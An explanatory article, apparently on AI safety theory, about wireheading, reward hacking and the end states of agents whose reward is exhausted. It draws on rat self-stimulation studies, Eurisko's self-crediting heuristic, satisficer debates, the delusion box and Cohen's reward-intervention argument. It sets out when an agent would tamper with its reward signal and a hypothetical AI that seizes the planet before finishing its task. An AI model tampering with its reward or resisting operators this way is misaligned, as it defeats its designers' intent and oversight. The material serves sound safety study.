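# Wireheading and other end states of agents whose reward is exhausted

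## What does it mean for an agent's reward to be exhausted?

An agent's reward is *exhausted* when the agent expects no available action to change it, whether the reward is stuck at its maximum, at zero or in between. This can happen because the agent has fully met its goal, because its goal is out of reach, or because it has wireheaded. An agent wireheads when it raises its reward signal by acting on the mechanism that produces the signal, without doing what the signal was meant to reward. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers took the term from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a pedal to send current into their own brains. An agent's *end state* is the behaviour it falls into once its reward is exhausted and does not leave without some change from outside.

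### Why only differences count

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of AI in which programs learn from numerical feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model. The world is in some state, and an *agent* picks an *action* that helps determine the next state. A reward function gives each state a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule, often partly random, by which it picks actions. A standard agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

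A simple example is a robot that cleans one room. At each step it receives a reward of 1 if its camera shows a clean floor and 0 if it shows dirt. The robot can either sweep or wait. Sweeping cleans a dirty floor with probability 0.8, waiting never cleans it, and no new dirt arrives.

The robot's *return* is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards *discounted*, that is, multiplied by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a floor that is clean from the next step onwards brings 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. On a dirty floor, sweeping until the job is done has an expected return of about 9.76. Waiting for one step and then sweeping has 0.9 times as much, about 8.78. The robot sweeps at once because of the gap between those two figures, 0.98, and the size of either figure has no bearing on the matter. If the owner paid it 5 more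 at every step, whatever the floor looked like, both returns would rise by 50 and the robot would behave exactly as before. (The bonus would matter if the robot could decide how long the run lasted, since a longer run would collect it more often.)

Once the floor is clean, sweeping and waiting both return 10, so the gap between them is gone. It would also be gone if the camera had jammed on an image of dirt, because both would return 0. The gap can therefore disappear either because the robot has succeeded or because it has no hope of succeeding. The robot's belief doesn't have to be true. If it wrongly takes a stain to be permanent, it has no reason to sweep until something corrects that belief.

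Some agents instead maximise a *utility function*, which scores outcomes or whole histories and need not depend on any reward signal. A robot of that kind might count the dirt it believes to be on the floor, whatever its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues make a related distinction between the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, and the *observed* reward, the number the agent receives.

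### Four ways for the differences to vanish

The simplest way for an agent to exhaust its reward is to complete its task. In Everitt and colleagues' running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The reward can't go any higher once every diamond is inside the area and every rock is outside. The cleaning robot likewise reaches its maximum reward when the floor is clean.

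A goal can also be unreachable. If the stain really is permanent, every action gives a reward of 0 at every step. The signal accurately reflects the state of the floor, but it doesn't help the agent choose what to do.

An agent can also exhaust its reward by fixing the signal at its maximum. A cleaning robot might tape a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, or write a 1 into the memory cell that holds its reward. Theorists often discuss a purer version, the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it perceives them. In these cases, the observed reward no longer matches the intended reward. Before the robot tapes up the photograph, it may stand to gain much more return by doing so, which means exhaustion is a result of the tampering and doesn't explain why the robot did it.

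The last case is a *self-supplied reward*, which the agent's own outputs determine, as when the robot grades its own sweeping. Such a reward can stop tracking the task well before it becomes constant. For a while, some actions may still earn better grades than others, but the grades depend more on the robot's grading habits than on how clean the floor is. If training ends with the robot grading every attempt 1, the reward no longer differs between attempts.

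Whether any of these end states lasts depends on what might disturb it, so "stable" can mean at least three things. An end state is stable against the agent's own choices if no alternative looks better to the agent. It is stable under further training if more training would leave the policy unchanged. A training update strengthens actions that scored better than the average alternative, so a reward that is the same for every action does not change the policy by itself. Finally, an end state is stable against outside events if they would not end it.

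When the robot waits on a clean floor, a dropped biscuit is enough to set it sweeping again. When a photograph is taped over its lens, a biscuit has no effect because the picture stays the same, but the owner can still get the robot out of this state by pulling off the tape. If the robot could remove the tape itself, its reward would not be exhausted in the strict sense, since that action would lower it from 1 to 0. The robot would then have a reason to leave the tape on, whereas an exact tie between all actions would give it no reason to stay in its current state or leave it.

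### The rats and the pedal

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) traces the term "wirehead" to the work of the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). They had meant to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. *James Olds* (1999), a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences, says that Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered in an open field, and noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last one.

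The two then tested the effect in a box with a lever. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, pressed the lever repeatedly for a brief pulse of current and no other reward. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the two inferred that the pulse was rewarding in itself, since it reinforced pressing about as well as natural rewards do. The septal rats responded over 75% of the time with the current on and under 22% with it off, according to the revision notes in SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

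Four years later, Olds (1958) reviewed the experiments that had followed in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, the rate was 200 an hour or more, and for some electrode sites it reached 7,000. The current lasted at most half a second per press, so the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. To measure the strength of the drive, Olds made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation endured shocks to the feet that were far more painful than those endured for a meal by rats that had gone 24 hours without food.

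Popular accounts go further. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, says some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Yampolskiy writes that they pressed without rest, lost all interest in sleep, food and water, and died early. He is wrong that they never rested. One rat that Olds describes, with its electrode in the hypothalamus (a deep brain region that helps control hunger and thirst), stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward, in the telencephalon, showed something like ordinary satiation. One that pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

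The evidence on food is more mixed. In a 1956 article, partly reprinted on HedWeb's *James Olds* page, Olds described a rat, unfed for 24 hours, that stopped for stimulation on its way to food and never went on to eat. This shows that a hungry rat would pass up a meal, but not that it would starve to death. Starvation seems to have entered the literature through later experiments that made rats choose between the lever and food. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015), a study of rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that carries reward signals, cites a series of these experiments in which the animals chose the lever even when that led to starvation. The choice could depend on the strength of the current, however. In tests with thirsty rats, the animals preferred strong current to water, but water to weaker current.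 The popular story therefore has a basis in forced-choice experiments, but it is a mistake to attribute it to Olds and Milner.

In the 2015 study, rats received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks, whatever they did. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight steadily with the current still on. The comparison with the pedal is rough, because the type of stimulation also differed, but the result is what we would expect from the robot's arithmetic. A bonus that arrives regardless of behaviour does not change the ranking of actions, so eating still beats not eating. The rat at the pedal had to press again for every half-second of current, so its reward was not exhausted, and it worked extremely hard.

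### Eurisko

Yampolskiy's two examples of wireheading by a machine both come from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. Eurisko searched for new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields from set theory to chip design. It could rewrite its own rules by applying its heuristics to one another. Each rule had a number called its Worth, between 0 and 1000, that rose and fell with how useful the rule had proved. Worth was similar to a reward in that it affected which rules Eurisko relied on, but it was not a reward in the cleaning robot's sense, because no part of the program maximised its sum over time.

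In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes how H59, one of the first heuristics the program produced, almost immediately reached a Worth of 999. He could not at first see why it rated so highly, but closer monitoring showed that whenever the program made a conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist George Johnson, in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), wrote that the heuristic had in effect "learned how to cheat". Such cheating was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard written there. Lenat's solution was a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

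Eurisko kept running despite H59, which received credit for other rules' discoveries and would have received none if those rules had stopped. In the second case, which is less well documented, Eurisko did halt. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's recollection of coming in some mornings to find the program "dead". Overnight it had changed its own rules of judgment so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it then met the new standard perfectly by doing nothing until morning. Yampolskiy credits the passage to Lenat's work of 1983, but the *EURISKO* paper of that year does not contain it.

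The story is consistent with the paper, which reports that Lenat left Eurisko running overnight, reviewed the results and weeded out bad heuristics each morning, and that letting the program modify its own control code had always led to bugs. It is best treated as a plausible anecdote. If it is accurate, none of the program's own choices ended the idle state during the rest of the night, and nothing outside disturbed it until Lenat arrived.

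Another of Lenat's bugs was shorter-lived. During an experiment he calls ill-advised, Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko chose that heuristic as one of the first to eliminate, which fixed the bug.

### Wireheading and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is the broader term for an agent scoring highly on a flawed reward without doing what its designers intended. The cleaning robot hacks its reward if it pushes the dirt under the sofa, out of the camera's view. The camera still works and the reward rule still runs as written, but the rule is a poor description of a clean room. Covering the lens is wireheading, because it interferes with the equipment that produces the reward.

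Eurisko provides examples of both. Lenat entered it in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules, and its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and crewed them with 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The game's designers had not foreseen this loophole, but it served Lenat's goal of winning. The ships exploited the rules without changing how battles were scored, whereas the heuristic H59 altered the record that Eurisko used to assign credit.

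Writers differ on what counts as wireheading. Everitt and colleagues prefer the term "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process, and exclude merely gaming the reward function. The essay *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves "wireheading" for direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, and gives separate names to changing the reward function and to feeding it false inputs. By that definition, writing a 1 into the robot's reward memory is wireheading, but putting the photograph over the lens isn't. A wider usage that covers all three kinds of interference is more convenient for discussing exhaustion, since each can hold a reward at its maximum.

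Hacking a reward doesn't always flatten it, meaning that some actions can still earn more than others. Eurisko spent some 1,300 hours of computing time on fleet design, and for much of that time it kept replacing one odd fleet with a better one. But hacking can flatten a reward, as when the cleaning robot hides the dirt under the sofa. The camera then shows a clean floor at every step, so the robot earns the same reward whether it sweeps or waits, just as it would if it had cleaned the floor.

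## What does an optimiser do when no action can improve its score?

The rule "take the action with the highest expected return" doesn't determine what a cleaning robot does on a spotless floor or in front of a permanent stain. The robot has succeeded in the first case and failed in the second, but in both, sweeping and waiting have the same expected return, so the rule allows either.

Let Q(a) be the return the agent expects if it takes action a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. An optimiser chooses an action with the largest Q(a). There is usually only one, but when Q(a) is the same for every action, the optimiser could choose any action available to it.

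### How agents break ties

When sweeping and waiting have the same return, the robot's program still has to output an action, so something other than the rule decides. If the code works through a list and keeps the first action with the highest return, the robot will sweep a clean floor forever if "sweep" is listed first, and never move if "wait" is. If the code picks at random among the best actions, the robot sweeps about half the time. If the returns are estimates, an error in the ninth decimal place can determine which action it takes. A robot may also follow a policy from earlier training without comparing returns at all, and it would then probably keep sweeping because sweeping used to earn reward.

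Many objectives also include small rewards or penalties that have little to do with the main goal. Suppose each sweep lowers the robot's reward by 0.001 to account for electricity. While there is dirt to remove, this penalty is too small to matter against a gap of 0.98. Once that gap has closed, the penalty determines what the robot does, and it waits. Like the robot that could pull the tape off its own lens, it now has a reason to stay as it is. A small bonus for movement would instead keep it sweeping. Predicting what an optimiser will do after it has succeeded, or failed for good, therefore requires looking at parts of its design that hardly affected its behaviour before.

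### Armstrong's arguments about satisficers

A *satisficer* produces ties by design, because it accepts any option that meets a set threshold rather than looking for the best one. The idea appeals to people who worry about what a powerful optimiser might do to gain the last bit of utility. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued against it in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

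Armstrong's satisficer values each paperclip at 1 and has a target expected utility of 9, so it meets that target once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. A *maximiser*, which always takes the option with the highest expected utility, can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer in the same position, because the satisficer will sometimes settle for less. (Armstrong sets aside cases in which other agents punish maximisers.) So if the satisficer can rewrite its own code and has a plan that would reach its target, it could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser. This is easier if the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concluded that people should treat satisficers as no safer than maximisers unless the designers have ruled out every version of this move.

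The comparison between the two agents shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, as is every other plan that reaches 9. Armstrong concludes that it is likely by assuming that the satisficer will take the easiest route. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which becoming a maximiser is the only way to reach the target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because it meets her target. Her expected utility is therefore half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for 10, which would raise her expected utility to exactly 9.

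The example depends on Sally judging each offer separately as it comes. Other commenters noted that if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9. She would then behave like a maximiser in this game without rewriting anything, but would remain a satisficer wherever several strategies met the target.

A deeper objection is that Armstrong put the threshold in the wrong place, by applying it to the expected number of paperclips. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would satisfy his agent, because the expected number is 10 and the threshold is 9. One commenter suggested capping utility at nine paperclips before taking any average. An agent with this utility function would turn down the gamble and make nine paperclips. It would also have no reason to copy Sally, because prizes of 9 and 10 would both count as 9, leaving her with 8.5 whether or not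 she rewrote herself.

In reply to a similar proposal, Armstrong said that such an agent is just a maximiser with a ceiling on its utility, and both sides agreed that the dispute was mostly about words. The objection defeats the 2011 argument for agents of this kind, but it leaves the flattened agent indifferent between all the ways of making nine or more paperclips. By 2015, Armstrong thought this indifference was the real problem with satisficers.

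Armstrong's new example was an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button to make a single paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else. It could also turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would press the button too, or adopt an unrelated goal that happened to involve pressing it. It could even send out a second agent to convert the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these plans meet the threshold. A satisficer's design doesn't define the "minimum" that people imagine it will do. Armstrong concluded that designers have to build this in deliberately, and LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists two posts in which he took up the task within a week, *Defining a limited satisficer* and *Creating a satisficer*.

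In practice, the plan a satisficer adopts depends on the order in which it considers its options. If it considers simple plans first, it will probably press the button and stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same difficulty in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the example of an AI that stops searching when it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. The first plan it finds might be the one that makes success as likely as possible, whatever the side effects, and the AI would have no reason to look for another.

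The obvious remedy is to penalise effort. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post proposed subtracting whatever the agent spends on optimising from its tally of paperclips, so that it stops when further effort would subtract more than it adds. Like the robot's electricity charge, this works well against the more elaborate plans, since converting the universe into cream cheese surely takes more effort than pressing a button. But the penalty covers only what the designer thought to include. An agent might start a self-replicating machine with little effort, then stop while the machine carried on. One commenter thought the real problem was that a satisficer might build a helper that goes on gathering resources unsupervised, rather than that it might want to become a maximiser.

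Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough. One version requires an outcome at least as good as the person could achieve with a certain level of effort. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, grants that this version avoids some of the usual counterexamples but still finds its verdicts worrying.

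### Why an agent might never stop checking

Exact ties are rarer than these examples suggest, because an agent is seldom certain that it has succeeded. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It stops production at a million, but it may have miscounted, some clips may be faulty, and its memory of making them may be false. It can always raise its expected utility slightly by counting again, reinspecting each clip or building more computers to work out what might have gone wrong. Bostrom concludes that it could go on turning the world into infrastructure for checking. Widening the target to anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't help, since the AI still can't be certain that it has succeeded.

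Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), considers an agent whose goal is to make just ten paperclips. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if ten paperclips exist at the end and 0 if they don't, and it believes with probability 0.99 that they exist. It can run a check that would catch a shortfall nine times out of ten, and then make any missing clips. This cuts the chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.001 and raises expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999, so the check is worth making if it lowers expected utility by less than 0.009 in other ways.

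Counting is valuable only because the agent can repair a shortfall. If it could count its paperclips but no longer make any, a count might move its credence that it has reached its target close to 1 or close to 0, but its expected credence would still be 0.99, so counting would be worth nothing.

If each further check also catches nine shortfalls in ten, the second is worth 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. All the checks the agent could ever make are worth only 0.01 between them. At a cost of 0.0005 each, it makes two and stops. Bostrom's conclusion therefore needs checks that cost the agent next to nothing by its own measure. That is plausible in the case he has in mind, where nobody can stop the AI and its utility function counts only paperclips, because using up land, electricity or people then costs it no utility. An agent with several goals would have to divert resources from the others,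 which is probably one reason why people don't recount their paperclips for ever. (Rounding could also end the checking. An agent that stored its credence as an ordinary 64-bit number would reach exactly 1 after fifteen checks, and then face a true tie.)

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to choose if their basic desires were random, and found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias is much weaker than a drive to check endlessly, but it suggests that the pull towards certainty isn't limited to paperclip maximisers.

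An agent may also take precautions before it achieves its goal. A commenter on Grace's summary describes an AI that has to make ten paperclips and then shut down, with no penalty for taking its time. People might interfere if it started at once, so it takes over the planet first. It then builds a heavily defended factory and checks the design repeatedly. It makes the ten paperclips and shuts down only when the universe is running out of usable energy, long after the takeover.

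A deadline would set a time after which the agent can no longer improve its score. If the goal is for ten paperclips to exist at noon, the agent has reason to check the count before noon, but nothing it does afterwards can affect the result. All its actions then score equally, and what it does depends on how it breaks ties.

An agent that must maintain a state never reaches the point where no action can improve its score. Once an agent has made ten paperclips, it has more to do only if it is unsure that it succeeded. If it must keep ten paperclips in existence, it also has to protect them from rust and thieves, even when it is certain that all ten are there. The cleaning robot has this kind of goal if new dirt can arrive, and so does an agent that has seized its own reward channel and must keep control of it.

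A satisficer could have a maintenance goal too, if its designers required its expected utility never to fall below the threshold. A reply under Armstrong's 2011 post explains that once the AI was above the threshold, it would blind itself or switch itself off, because its expectations could not fall if no new information arrived. The AI would still meet the requirement if its paperclips rusted, because the requirement applies only to its estimate of how many there are.

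### When the goal is out of reach

An agent can't easily be certain of failure either. Suppose the cleaning robot thinks a stain is equally likely to be permanent or removable. If it is removable, each sweep has a 0.8 chance of cleaning it, and a clean floor gives a reward of 10. The first sweep has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10, or 4. Each failed sweep multiplies the odds that the stain is permanent by five, so the expected gain falls to 1.33 for the second sweep, 0.31 for the third and 0.06 for the fourth. With a penalty of 0.1 per sweep, the robot gives up after three. With no penalty, it never has a reason to give up, though the expected gain from continuing soon becomes tiny.

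If the robot can also switch itself off, its choice depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative, which has not mattered so far. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, but it is defined precisely enough to prove theorems about.

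When AIXI predicts what it will perceive next, its probabilities can add up to less than 1. If it gives one possible percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other one 0.3, 0.2 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it perceives nothing more and takes no further action. They prove that the agent values death exactly as it would value being stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0. This is because an expected return is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and missing probability and a reward of 0 both add nothing to that sum.

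Martin and colleagues then consider a version of AIXI that knows from the start how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, this agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one. Both proofs assume that at least one action has a value other than 0. Martin and colleagues leave out cases where every action has value 0, saying that they involve no interesting decision. The robot in front of its permanent stain is one of these cases. Its reward is 0 at every step, the same as death, so it is indifferent between staying on and switching off.

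Shifting the robot's rewards removes the indifference. The table gives the best return it can expect from staying on. Switching off always returns 0.

| Situation | Rewards of 0 and 1 | Lowered by 1 | Raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Removable dirt | 9.76 | −0.24 | 19.76 |
| Permanent stain | 0 | −10 | 10 |

With the lowered rewards, the robot switches off when it meets a permanent stain. It also switches off for removable dirt, because even the one or two steps it would probably spend on a dirty floor score worse than switching off. With the raised rewards, it stays on even if the stain will never come out. Adding or subtracting a constant from each reward changes the robot's behaviour because the robot can decide how long it collects rewards.

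The effect comes from an unstated assumption about the value of death. Designers can remove that assumption by including an explicit death state, with its own reward, in the agent's model of the world. If they then shift that reward along with the rest, the agent's choices stay the same.

AIXI has to learn about its environment but can only observe its own survival, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that its surroundings are safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual course tends to zero, even when the true risk persists. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, but only because it never jumps. For an agent with negative rewards, surviving a risky attempt to end its run would likewise count as evidence that the method doesn't work.

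Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a *tripwire*, a mechanism that shuts an AI down before it becomes dangerous. An AI with such rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, instead of making itself more intelligent. They accept that an agent trying to destroy itself would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to do so would be a serious design problem. The robot illustrates another difficulty, that an agent with an easy way out may never do any work.

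### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have tried to specify what an agent should do once it has done enough. Their series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024) describes agents that pursue an *aspiration*, a target they should neither miss nor exceed. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024), by Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, sets out the simplest design, in which the target is an expected total, such as the number of apples a household robot brings home.

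The agent first calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each action. In one example, a robot can walk to the market, take public transport, which gets it there two times in three, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three or six apples. The expected total is therefore between 3 and 6 for walking, between 2 and 4 for public transport, and 0 for staying at home. If the target is 2.5, the robot could, with probability 5/6, walk and buy three apples, and otherwise stay at home. It could also take public transport and, if it reached the market, aim for an average of 3.75 apples by buying three with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. With a two-in-three chance of getting there, the expected total is again 2.5.

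Heitzig and colleagues prove that, if the agent's model of the world is correct, their algorithm hits the target exactly whenever the target lies between the lowest and highest possible totals. This answers Armstrong's 2011 argument in most cases, because becoming a maximiser would make the agent overshoot unless the target happened to be the maximum. If the target is out of range, the agent can discover this before it acts, but the theorem doesn't cover what it should do next.

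Hitting a target on average is not enough for safety. An agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature could do so by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average. The algorithm therefore favours intermediate actions, and it leaves the agent free to choose among many of them. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. They also use the agent's freedom of choice to make it safer. Among the actions that still allow it to meet its target, they propose favouring those that keep the result predictable, stay close to a familiar policy or avoid putting the agent in a position to cause great disorder. They advise against optimising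 these criteria fully, and suggest choosing partly at random, with safer actions more likely.

This design also breaks ties, but here the designers decide how. It answers much of Armstrong's 2015 complaint, provided the criteria capture what people mean by a modest way of doing the job. It can even reverse the change he predicted in 2011. An agent that starts as a satisficer, with a target of "at least this much", may narrow its target until the maximum is no longer acceptable.

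The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. Dima and colleagues assume that the agent knows the probability of every outcome, that the world has a finite number of states, and that no state ever recurs. Every run must therefore end, so endless checking can't arise within the model. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer also assume that the agent is then inactive until it receives another task. Neither the ending nor the inactivity would be guaranteed for a real agent that had to learn about its surroundings. The team began with learning agents but switched to planning with a known model after running into trouble with the learning algorithms. Later experiments with a single quantity suggest that learning may be workable.

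The method also does not prevent an agent from meeting its own target exactly while setting another machine to maximise. Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) that their rule against maximising might need to cover maximisation by other agents too, but they leave that problem outside the project for now.

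## When does an agent seize its own reward signal?

A cleaning robot that earns a reward of 0.9 per step by sweeping could earn 1 per step by taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera lens. But the robot may not be sure the trick would work, and it would get less cleaning done if the attempt failed. The confidence it needs before trying depends on how much reward it earns by sweeping and how much it would lose in a failed attempt.

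### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) puts a delusion box between an agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program. The action goes to the environment, the box runs the program on whatever the environment sends back, and the agent perceives only the result. At first the program changes nothing. Nothing in the environment can read the program, so nothing there can react to how the agent uses it.

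The reward-maximising agent is a relative of AIXI, the ideal learner. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and maximises the expected sum over a fixed number of future steps. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1 and still receive all other information.

Let p be the agent's credence that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. An attempt to use the box earns 1 per step if there is a box and at least 0 if there isn't, so its value per step is at least p. Leaving the box alone earns r̄ if there is one and at most 1 if there isn't, so its value is at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent is therefore certain to prefer the box once

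p > p·r̄ + 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects no reward from honest work will use the box by the time its credence passes 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.67 if honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and to 0.91 if it earns 0.9.

These figures are upper limits. They are derived by assuming that a failed attempt at the box earns nothing for the whole run, and that an agent that abstains in a world without a box receives the maximum reward at every step. Few agents face such a choice, so a real agent would probably switch much earlier. In the last two columns of the table, honest work instead earns r̄ whether or not there is a box, and in the final column a failed attempt also wastes only one step in a run of 100.

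| Honest reward per step (r̄) | Ring and Orseau's bound | Honest work always earns r̄ | Failure also costs only one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | anything above 0 | anything above 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

In every column the threshold rises with r̄. An agent that is sure of earning 1 at every step has nothing to gain from the box, and Everitt and colleagues make the same exception for a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward. Success can therefore remove the reason to wirehead only if the agent expects that success to be complete and lasting.

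Ring and Orseau also consider an agent with a goal that it can reach only once, where the agent judges whether it has succeeded from its observations alone. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the real route takes l steps, but a string of k fake observations would satisfy the goal. Using the box is worth at least p·2⁻ᵏ and the honest route is worth 2⁻ˡ, so the agent uses the box if p exceeds 2ᵏ⁻ˡ. If the real route takes ten steps and three fake observations would do, any credence above 1/128 (less than 1%) is enough. If the real route is as short as the fake one, the argument doesn't show that the agent would cheat.

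This agent has to replace what it sees, so it does blind itself, though only until the goal registers as complete. Nothing it does afterwards can add to its score. The reward-maximiser, in contrast, needs the box at every step. (Of the two other agents that Ring and Orseau examine, the one that tries to predict its inputs also uses the box, and the one that seeks knowledge doesn't use it consistently.)

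Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems. They make two important assumptions. The first is that the agent can't die, so it has nothing to lose inside the box. When they drop this assumption, they argue that the reward-maximiser comes to resemble an agent whose only aim is to survive. The second is that the agent has already explored enough for its credence in the box to rise as high as the argument requires.

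*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a small version of the same choice. The agent moves around a grid looking for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. If the agent could earn 100 a step from the reward tile, it would be justified in visiting the other tile even if it assigned a probability of only one in 10¹⁴ to the tile having this effect. The demonstration shows what the theory implies when nothing limits the size of the reward, but it doesn't measure how often agents wirehead.

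Another run of the same software shows why the assumption about exploration matters. The agent began with a strong but false belief that the squares next to it were traps. It expected to lose 5 points a step forever in a trap but only 1 point a step by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run and never found out that there were no traps. An agent that believed tampering was that dangerous would have no reason to test its belief either.

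### The signal and the world

The agents in the delusion-box model value their inputs by definition. Designers usually intend reward to represent something else, such as the state of a floor, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation would let a learner determine what the reward represents.

Michael Cohen uses the example of a magic box to explain the problem in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which the reward is the number the camera reads.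 The two numbers have always been equal, so both models fit the agent's whole history equally well.

The agent can distinguish the models by sliding a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. Its reward is then 1, whatever the box displays, which refutes the distal model. This result was almost certain, because the agent's reward depends on what reaches it. Whenever the agent interferes with the chain between the world and its reward, the result favours a model that puts the reward on the agent's side of the interference.

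One of the interviewers suggested staging such interference during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the operators would also need a channel for telling it. If they press a button to cancel a reward, a slightly longer proximal model fits the new data, in which the reward is the number the camera records when nobody is pressing the button. He acknowledged that enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model too elaborate for the agent to take seriously, and said he would like people to investigate this.

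Whether an agent should run the test depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.9 per step from honest work and gives up one step's reward to run the test. If the test shows that the proximal model is right, the agent can get 1 per step from then on. Over 1,000 later steps it would gain 100, so it should run the test if it gives the proximal model a probability above 0.009. If it discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the total gain is worth only 0.9. This is no more than the reward it gives up, so the agent has no reason to run the test even if it is certain that the proximal model is right.

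In a 2022 essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument and says how much he trusts each. The first four give an agent a reason to intervene in its reward. The other two concern whether it would succeed if people tried to stop it.

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do.* Cohen's example is an agent that counsels a depressed patient, which could hardly outdo a human therapist if it were worse at guessing what was wrong. The main objection is that the agent may form such hypotheses without caring where its reward comes from.
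2. *It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.* Cohen has himself designed a pessimistic agent that breaks this assumption. Training that keeps an agent close to human behaviour might break it too, and some developers use such training for other reasons.
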